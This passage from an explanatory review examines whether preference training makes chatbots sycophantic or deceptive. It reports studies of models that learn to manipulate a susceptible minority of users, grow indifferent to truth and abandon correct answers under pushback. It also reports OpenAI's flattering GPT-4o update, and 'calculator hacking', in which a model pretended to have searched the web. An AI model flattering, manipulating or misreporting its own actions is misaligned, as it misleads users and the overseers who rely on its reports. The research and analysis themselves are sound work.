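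They also retested only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model lacked the story too, so its results are open to the same objection. The case against the programming result is weaker. The code for that experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. This is a plausible alternative explanation for some of the evaluators' confusion, but nobody has tested it by running a corrected version.

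The original team replied that it had limited the information intentionally. It argued that people with a few minutes to spare can't check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the article imitates how they judge. It also pointed out that judges in an earlier study of AI debate had worked without the full text, that it never instructed a model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, and that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts. The critics responded that judges in the debate study had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

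The reply is more convincing as a reason to hide the story from the reward model than from the chatbot. Raters do often judge material they haven't read properly. But even a hurried rater can look up one suspicious quotation, as the evaluators in this study could, whereas the reward model could not check anything. A rater's lack of time is also no reason to hide the story from the chatbot, which would usually have the whole document in a real product.

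Criticism of the training code does not change the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from these trained models. But the critics have shown that, in the setting they retested, the failure to become more accurate depended on unusual conditions, so the rise of 24 percentage points is not a good estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. Better accuracy could also outweigh more persuasive errors. If people accepted 70% of the corrected model's wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, they would be misled on about 20% of all questions, compared with about 22% for the original model before training.

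### Pleasing the users who can be misled

The critics accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial products, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. A chatbot can often predict from a user's messages what sort of reply she would like.

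In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned behaviour aimed at a small minority of users who were susceptible to it.

The reweighting formula given earlier shows how this can happen without anything like a plan. Suppose 5% of users give a manipulative reply one point more than an honest one, while the other 95% give it one point less. Suppose also that users' messages reveal which group they belong to, and that the starting model replies manipulatively 10% of the time to everyone. At an optimisation pressure of 4, the rate of manipulative replies rises to 86% for users who reward them and falls to 0.2% for everyone else. Across all users, the rate drops from 10% to about 4.5%.

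A developer who checked only the average would conclude that training had made the model safer. Testing on ordinary prompts might not reveal the problem, because they lack the signs of susceptibility that trigger the manipulation. Annotators reading a random sample of conversations would see few bad ones, though they might well recognise those few, since they are not the ones being flattered.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how common susceptible people are or how strongly they reward manipulation. Real users also leave, complain or discover later that the advice was bad, and a single rating at the end of a conversation captures little of that. The simulation does show that training can lead a model to pick out a small group whose feedback differs from everyone else's. Most users' objections to being manipulated therefore matter less than one might hope. OpenAI's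 flattering update of April 2025 involved real users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment.

### Indifference to truth

A chatbot that states a falsehood may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but not use it. The chatbot in the reading experiment mostly lacked the knowledge, because it had seen only a tenth of the story. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility and reported that models became more indifferent to truth after RLHF. The title uses "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, from a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

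Detecting indifference in this sense requires comparing what a model asserts with how likely it rates each claim to be true, because a count of false statements can't reveal it. For example, a model might endorse 90% of the claims it rates as probably true and 20% of those it rates as probably false before training, then 95% and 90% afterwards. It may have retained all its knowledge, but its own assessment would now hardly affect what it says. A consistent liar would instead endorse mainly the claims it rated as false.

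The right remedy depends on whether a model is ignorant of the truth or indifferent to it. More facts or a search tool would help an ignorant model but do little for an indifferent one, which needs to be rewarded for statements that match its own assessment of the facts. Indifference also fits the way reward models behave. If confident endorsement scores well whatever the facts, as it did in several of the audits by Fein and colleagues, training doesn't reward the model for keeping its statements consistent with its assessment.

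Measuring a model's indifference to truth requires knowing what it considers true, and the obvious measure is the probability it assigns to a claim. Comparisons of calibration before and after preference training suggest that the training can make these probabilities less reliable. If a model's assertions match its probabilities less closely after training, that could be partly because the probabilities have become a worse measure of what it considers true. Indifference also doesn't imply that anyone is misled, since people may recognise empty phrases as empty.

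### What the judge could have known

The experiments differ most in whether the source of the reward could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Could it tell right from wrong? | Did true quality improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Small models copying a 6-billion-parameter model | Only by the larger model's standard | At first, then it fell |
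| Wen and colleagues, reading | Reward models without the story | No | Barely |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | The two easiest tests | Only for simple faults | Barely |
| Wen and colleagues, true reward | Known answers or the full set of tests | Yes | Yes |
| Chandna and colleagues, corrected | A reward model with the full story | Often | Yes, from 49% to 72% |

Accuracy improved when the reward carried information about the truth and stalled when it carried little or none. This agrees with the theory about judges who see only part of what happened. Matching the rows to real situations is harder, but a contractor comparing two summaries of a document she has open is close to the last row, while a user asking about a medical condition he knows nothing about is closer to the second row.

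These rows don't divide cleanly into annotator feedback and user feedback. The general reward model in the reading experiment was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people judge replies to their own questions, so its training data resembled user feedback more than paid annotation. None of these experiments changed only who gave the ratings.

It is also unclear whether larger chatbots would behave the same way. Those in the reading and programming experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. A more capable model should find the right answer more often, which makes honesty an easier way to earn reward, but it should also write better arguments when it is wrong. Gao and colleagues tested chatbots of two sizes and found that they exploited the reward model to almost the same extent, but noted that neither was capable of deliberately manipulating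 it.

Neither team running the reading experiments tested a chatbot that had the full story with a reward model that didn't. Wen and colleagues restricted both models' access to the story, and their critics either gave both the full story or restricted both again. The untested combination would be informative because it matches the position of a well-informed chatbot whose user can't check the answer. Accuracy might still rise there, if true answers are easier to argue for because the story supports them. If the chatbot instead learned to argue for whichever answer sounded better, lack of access to the story couldn't explain the result.

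## Comparisons between training stages: which failures exist before human feedback?

Testing the same model before and after each stage of post-training can help show whether preference training makes chatbots sycophantic. Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination implies that base models state falsehoods before any human feedback, though preference training seems to make their confidence less reliable. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether sycophancy also exists before human feedback.

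### The dispute over base models

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large test of whether models side with the user in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each prompt began with a short biography in which the user stated an opinion, for instance that research on language generation was going well. The user then asked whether the model agreed with a related claim and gave it two options. Larger models sided with the user more often, but the number of RLHF steps made little difference, and even models with no RLHF agreed about as often as the others. They suggested that base models learn this from web pages where like-minded people talk to each other.

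The researcher who writes as nostalgebraist then ran one of these tests on OpenAI's base models. The models sided with the user barely more often than chance, whatever their size. Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models sided with the user much more often, but two models fine-tuned by the same method differed considerably in how often they did, so the training data probably mattered too.

One possible explanation for the different results was the prompt. Anthropic's version started the model's reply with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist's first run left out. Adding it raised the largest older base model's agreement rate from about 54% to 57%. Another way of scoring the answers gave similar results. Some readers wondered whether Anthropic's "zero-step" model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez replied that it had not. The remaining possible explanation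 is a difference between the models, which were trained on different collections of text.

Later results put OpenAI's base models in the minority. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with at least 62 billion parameters, and that instruction tuning increased it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that three recent open base models agreed with the user 71 to 72% of the time on Perez's questions, where 50% is neutral. Researchers still cite the 2022 study for the opposite conclusion. For example, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites it as showing that RLHF can amplify sycophancy.

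### A stronger pull or a weaker grip

Most studies count how often a user's suggestion changes a model's answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this count mixes how strongly the suggestion pulls with how firmly the model held its answer. They separate the two with multiple-choice questions. The model's lead is the log of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one, and the "push" is how much of the lead the suggestion removes:

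$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\text{own})}{p_0(\text{suggested})} - \log\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{suggested})}$$

Here *p*₀ is the probability without the suggestion and *p* the probability with it. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1. A push of 1.5 would change its answer. If post-training changes those probabilities to 95% and 1%, the lead becomes 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The post-trained model looks more independent, although the user influences it just as much.

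This is roughly what happened in 13 versions of five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy on most datasets changed by only a few points. Every base model was already swayed by claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten such pairs of suggestions across models and datasets, and base and released models ranked the two suggestions in the same order in 196 of 200 cases.

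The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no endorsement, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. A base model seems to become more likely to output a letter simply because that letter has just appeared in its prompt, so "deference" may be too strong a word for some of this effect.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. If the user named an alternative, several post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would change high-confidence answers less often.

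They conclude that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining and to give way in conversation during post-training. This explains why studies of different behaviours disagreed, but not the dispute over OpenAI's base models, where both sides used the same kind of question. Base models may also keep their answers simply because repeating an earlier answer is often a likely way to continue a text.

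### Following the same model through training

Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. As training went on, the model more often praised arguments that users said they liked and more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. It already did both before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. The reward model evidently didn't discourage either behavior enough to remove it.

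The same reward model had a different effect when the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3. Mistakes about poets and agreement with users' wrong answers to factual questions both became less common. The covariance equation of Shapira and colleagues allows for this difference because the effect of a reward depends on the answers the starting model tends to give. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts.

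Commercial developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of a model, but some open projects do. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on three of these open models at every stage of training. The first, SycEval, measures how often a model changes a correct mathematical or medical answer to a wrong one after increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second uses Perez's opinion questions. The third, ELEPHANT, covers social sycophancy, including excessive reassurance and failure to challenge a user's assumptions.

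| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
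| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Social sycophancy increased far more between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. One of the largest late increases came from the stage with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's score on opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%. There is no obvious reason why that stage would increase agreement about politics or philosophy.

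Yang and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned models always scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models and at least 85% as high as the released models. On the opinion test, these ratios understate the importance of the later stages, because even a neutral model scores 50%. OLMo 3's fine-tuned version had 85% of the released model's score but only 68% of its excess over 50%.

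A substantial reward for agreement can also produce only a small change late in training when agreement is already high. By the reweighting formula given earlier, a reward gap of 0.5 at pressure 1 would raise agreement only from 92% to 95%. SmolLM3's agreement on opinions was already 92% before preference training, so its flat score is weak evidence of what the preference data favoured.

The first three rows seem to contradict the finding that base models resist pushback. This is probably because base models often change their answers for no reason, and a test that counts every change from right to wrong includes those changes. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, controlled for this. They asked the model whether an action was morally wrong or acceptable and wrote its first verdict themselves. The user then disagreed, questioned the verdict or made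 an irrelevant remark. OLMo 3, tested after its first stage of pretraining, reversed the verdict 46% of the time when the user only made an irrelevant remark.

They subtracted this background rate and followed 30 lineages through 741 versions, 504 of them from pretraining. A lineage is the path from a base model to one released model. In most lineages, models changed their answers in response to disagreement before post-training. For OLMo 3, an opposing opinion added 24 percentage points to the reversal rate at the end of the first stage, and 59 points after 2,000 steps of "mid-training", a later phase of text prediction in which the developers mixed in instructions and answers. For Apertus, the effect changed little until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the effect typically rose or fell by 11 points between the base model and the release.

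These results still conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that base models rarely gave way. The two teams used different models and questions, and a model may abandon a verdict that researchers wrote for it more easily than its own answer. The OLMo 3 result also makes it harder to treat a base model as a clean starting point. The model had been trained only to predict text, but some of that text already resembled chatbot conversations.

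Preference training may also change which users a model misleads, even when the overall rate stays the same. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share the same 8-billion-parameter base model. In one test item, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of reversing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but Llama's only from 49% to 60%. After accounting for reversals without pressure, Huang and Cai found that the base model's behaviour predicted almost nothing about which questions the released model would reverse on under pressure. The behaviour of the version after preference training usually predicted most of this pattern.

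### When preference training does raise the rate

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly at the same stage.

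Both models changed in the same direction as in the table above, though OLMo 3 rose 20 points here and only 3.3 on SycEval. SycEval's stronger rebuttals had already swayed the fine-tuned model 60% of the time. Yao and colleagues also found that preference training reduced Tülu 3's tendency to give in. Three teams using different tests therefore agree that preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

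OLMo 3's rise came, unexpectedly, from how its training pairs were chosen. Its developers trained it directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model. For about half of the pairs, no person or model judged which answer was better. The developers marked an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred to one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model happened to give way to users 22.5 times as often.

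Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned OLMo 3 on these pairs alone and got a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts, answers and starting model were the same, so the labels caused the difference. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as ordinary preference training did, which suggests that the contrast between the two answers matters.

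OLMo 3 apparently picked up the larger model's habit of giving way from subtle differences spread over many ordinary answers. By a language model's count, the preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Almost none of the data involved a user correcting the model. Across 15 pairs of source models, the ratio between their rates of giving way predicted the trained model's rate fairly well (R² of 0.76). However, the larger models were often also more sycophantic, so some other difference in ability could contribute to this pattern.

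This is strong evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, but also evidence that human approval is not always the reason. In OLMo 3, sycophancy seems to result largely from a design choice, because using different source models changes it drastically. Human approval could still cause sycophancy in systems trained on human ratings.

### Training a model to sound warm

Imitation can also make a model more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone, trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models (GPT-4o, two Llama models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen) to imitate the new replies, without using rewards or comparisons between answers.

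The warm models made more mistakes on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. When users added a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. The gap was 6.8 points on the unmodified questions, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra sycophancy, and the rest reflect a general loss of accuracy. When users expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.

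As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the test, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Simply instructing two models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

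People often soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, and a model trained on many such conversations may have learned to associate warmth with agreement. Training it to sound kind could then also make it agree more. The experiment shows that imitation can make sycophancy worse without a reward at that step. But all five models had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy would appear in a model with no preference training.

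### Separate directions inside the model

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over sycophantic answers, subtract the average over comparable honest answers, and treat the difference as a "direction". If adding this direction to the model's internal state makes its answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction is plausibly related to the behaviour.

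Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found distinct directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the other two, and this held across several model families and sizes. A developer could therefore reduce sycophantic praise without reducing sycophantic agreement.

Different forms of sycophancy may have separate causes, because they have separate directions and training can strengthen one without strengthening another. The stage comparisons also suggest this, since some forms rise while others fall. But being able to control them separately doesn't prove that their causes are separate. If raters like both praise and agreement, one set of ratings can reinforce both directions.

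Such directions can also form early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) traced "persona vectors", directions associated with character traits, through the pretraining of OLMo 3 and Apertus. According to Huang and Cai, the early directions, including one for sycophancy, could still steer the models after post-training. This suggests that post-training uses a representation the model already has, but it doesn't show that the base model would act on it as often as the post-trained model does.

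Yang and colleagues used a direction of this kind to look for the source of sycophancy in training data. On 20 open-ended prompts, adding the direction raised the sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but hardly changed OLMo 3's. On average, supervised fine-tuning examples matched the direction about as closely as preference examples did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The best-matching datasets often involved personas and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

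They infer that fine-tuning exposes a model to more sycophancy. For preference training, however, the average level of sycophancy matters less than the difference between preferred and rejected answers, as swapping the labels showed. In all three model families, the preferred answers matched the sycophancy direction more closely than the rejected ones. This is evidence that preference training contributes to sycophancy, although the paper's main conclusion is that its role is secondary.

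### What changes besides the reward

Successive versions of a model usually differ in their training examples, prompts, objective and amount of training. Huang and Cai acknowledge that they can find where behaviour changed without knowing which of these differences caused it. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else fixed, as the label swap did. Sharma and colleagues came close to this when they had one reward model choose among the same model's answers with and without a request for truthful replies. The reward model consistently chose more sycophantic answers without the request.

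The training stages are harder to separate than they appear. Much of the fine-tuning data for the open models in these studies came from commercial chatbots that had already undergone preference training. If human raters made those chatbots more agreeable, a new model could become more agreeable by imitating them, and researchers comparing its stages would attribute the change to supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the commercial developers haven't published their training data.

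## Developers' accounts of failures in released chatbots

Researchers outside the companies rarely see the rewards, training data and internal test results behind a commercial chatbot. Developers can see all of these, as well as how a model behaves with a huge number of users. OpenAI has published accounts of three failures in ChatGPT: a sudden increase in flattery in April 2025, increasingly frequent mentions of goblins, and web searches that the model only appeared to make. The strength of the evidence that a reward caused the failure varies considerably between cases.

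### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and had updated its personality and helpfulness several times by the following spring. It began releasing another update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

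OpenAI said on 2 May that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developers decide how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

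The reweighting formula given earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives corrections 0.5 more than agreeing answers, while the thumbs signal gives agreeing answers 0.4 more than corrections. Suppose also that some other change cuts the primary signal's preference for corrections from 0.5 to 0.3. If the starting model agrees with 30% of false beliefs and the optimisation pressure is 4, training has these effects:

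| Reward used in training | Extra reward for agreeing | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.5 | 5% |
| Primary signal and thumbs | −0.1 | 22% |
| Weakened primary signal | −0.3 | 11% |
| Weakened primary signal and thumbs | +0.1 | 39% |

Only the combined changes make the model more agreeable than it was before reinforcement learning, but each change alone would have made it noticeably more agreeable than the version users had before. OpenAI tested the changes one at a time, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Measuring agreement in those tests would have revealed the problem.

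These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish how much each signal counted, how it turned clicks into a reward, or how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. Based on its account, the thumbs signal could have caused nearly all of the increase in sycophancy or only a little of it. The role of memory is even less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

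OpenAI also didn't say what the primary signal was. If it was a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, the episode suggests that annotator feedback was restraining sycophancy while user feedback encouraged it. This would be evidence against the idea that all human approval pushes a chatbot towards flattery. If the primary signal came from written rules or something else, the episode provides little evidence about the effect of annotator feedback.

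### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two replies people prefer when they see both, and how much they use the product. In this case, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had also helped to train the model. If people click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, a model trained on those clicks should do well in the test whether or not its answers have improved. The favourable result was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked.

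OpenAI's expert testers were a more independent check, and some reported that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but this research wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI went with the A/B results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

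User feedback also helped end the episode, since OpenAI was monitoring it over the weekend along with early usage and internal signals. The company doesn't say which feedback mattered. Users can report flattery in a written complaint, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone liked a reply.

Restoring the old version removed the flattering behaviour, but it undid every change at once and so could not show which one was responsible. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", without claiming it was free of sycophancy. Its longer-term remedies mostly concern how it decides whether to release a model. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to give its testers' impressions more weight, and to block a launch over problems such as hallucination or personality even when the A/B results look good. It did not say whether it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down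 ratings as a reward.

### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame partly on GPT-4o's agreeableness. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, one suit filed in June 2026 alleges that the chatbot validated a young woman's suicidal thoughts and criticised her partner. Complaints from November 2025 allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch the model a day before a Google announcement. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes another suit, over the death of a 19-year-old student. OpenAI replied that his conversations were with an earlier version that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

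By June 2026 a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 related suits, and Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. These states accuse OpenAI of a wider range of wrongs, many resembling earlier claims against Meta. On 27 October another couple sued, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors. *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (Black Enterprise, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the case "incredibly heartbreaking". In December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations, and none of these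 accounts reports a trial or a judgment.

Most of the complaints concern GPT-4o as OpenAI launched it in May 2024, or conversations over many months, rather than the few days when the April 2025 update was live. In the student's case, the family's complaint quotes a conversation from 31 May 2025, a month after OpenAI restored the older version. If the allegations are accurate, the model was agreeable both before and after the faulty update. But a complaint presents one side's selection from a long record, and even an accurate account of the chatbot's answers would not show which reward, if any, led to them.

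### Goblins in the metaphors

In the best-documented of the three cases, ChatGPT developed a mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This caused little alarm, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated the cause.

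OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in the settings. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

This concentration might have come from the Nerdy system prompt alone, without any special training, because the prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. To check whether a reward contributed, OpenAI compared outputs that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

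OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. There must have been at least 21 datasets, the smallest number that can give a share of 76.2% (16 of 21). If outputs with creatures were as likely to score lower as higher in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, they would score higher in 16 or more of 21 only about once in 75 audits. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the creatures themselves, since an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. This makes little difference to the model's behaviour, because training makes every part of a high-scoring output more likely, including the parts that didn't raise its score.

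The habit also spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 10 to 30 in every thousand Nerdy outputs, they might triple from 0.1 to 0.3 in every thousand others. The reweighting formula would give roughly this result if the reward had applied to every prompt, but OpenAI had applied it only to the Nerdy ones. Shapira and colleagues' theorems do not cover this kind of spread between prompts. Warmth or agreement rewarded in one optional personality could presumably spread in the same way.

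Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI had retired that personality.

GPT-5.5 may therefore have learned by imitation a habit that a reward first produced in an earlier model. Yang and colleagues could not rule out that the sycophancy in their open models arose in a similar way. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the faulty reward, so the reward may also have affected it directly.

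OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins fell. It then removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress the mentions. The fall in March shows that the Nerdy prompt had been producing many of the mentions, but it doesn't test the reward's effect, because the model had not been retrained. OpenAI reports no comparison between models trained with and without the reward, and its late-April account gives no results for a model trained entirely after the fix. Because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together, an improvement in later models would not show how much each step had contributed.

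Even so, the goblin habit looks very much like a design artefact. A specific reward measurably favoured it, there is a plausible route by which it spread, and there is no sign that people in general want more goblins in their answers. The habit was unusually easy to study, because a computer can count the word "goblin", yet OpenAI still needed several months and three model releases to find the cause. A slight increase in unjustified confidence, or in siding with the user, would be much harder to notice and trace.

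### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1 also had a fault closer to a plausible falsehood. It sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. A user who asked how much rents had risen in a city might get a figure the model had calculated from numbers it already had, presented as something it had looked up. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes GPT-5.4's safety tests, lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

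OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the behaviour as a form of reward hacking, and as the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that the company identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The fuller technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, defines and measures the behaviour but does not identify which reward encouraged it. A reward that gave credit for opening the browser, without checking what the model did there, would produce this behaviour. So would a judge who saw only the final message and preferred answers that seemed to rest on research, as in the model of Lang and colleagues. A developer could correct the first problem fairly easily, but the second would cause trouble in many other tasks too. The published measurements don't distinguish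 between these two causes.

Williams and colleagues measured how common calculator hacking was by having a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, read samples of real conversations together with the chatbot's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it replies. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 35.2. GPT-5.1's rate appears only on a chart, but OpenAI describes it as the highest for any misaligned behaviour in its comparison of these models. It was probably above 300 per 100,000, since GPT-5.4's most common misaligned behaviour reached 322.

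If these figures are right, the behaviour became much rarer in GPT-5.2, then more than tripled in GPT-5.4. The samples contained roughly 20 cases for GPT-5.2 and 250 for GPT-5.4, too many for chance to explain the increase, although people may have been asking the two models for different things. A fully corrected fault should not come back, so either the correction was partial or the behaviour persisted some other way, perhaps through reused outputs, as the goblins did. The paper doesn't investigate this.

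OpenAI's pre-release estimates missed the increase. Williams and colleagues tested a way to predict a new model's behavior. They took real conversations with the previous model, deleted its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, this method predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the true rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less to changes in what users were asking. Whether the model fakes a search seems to depend on exactly how the product runs the model and its tools, so a laboratory test with a slightly different setup can make a model look much more honest than it is. The method did better with GPT-5.1 and would have revealed calculator hacking before release, but they established this only afterwards.

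### Other invented actions

Calculator hacking is one of several ways these models misdescribe what they have done or what they know. Williams and colleagues report the following rates per 100,000 replies.
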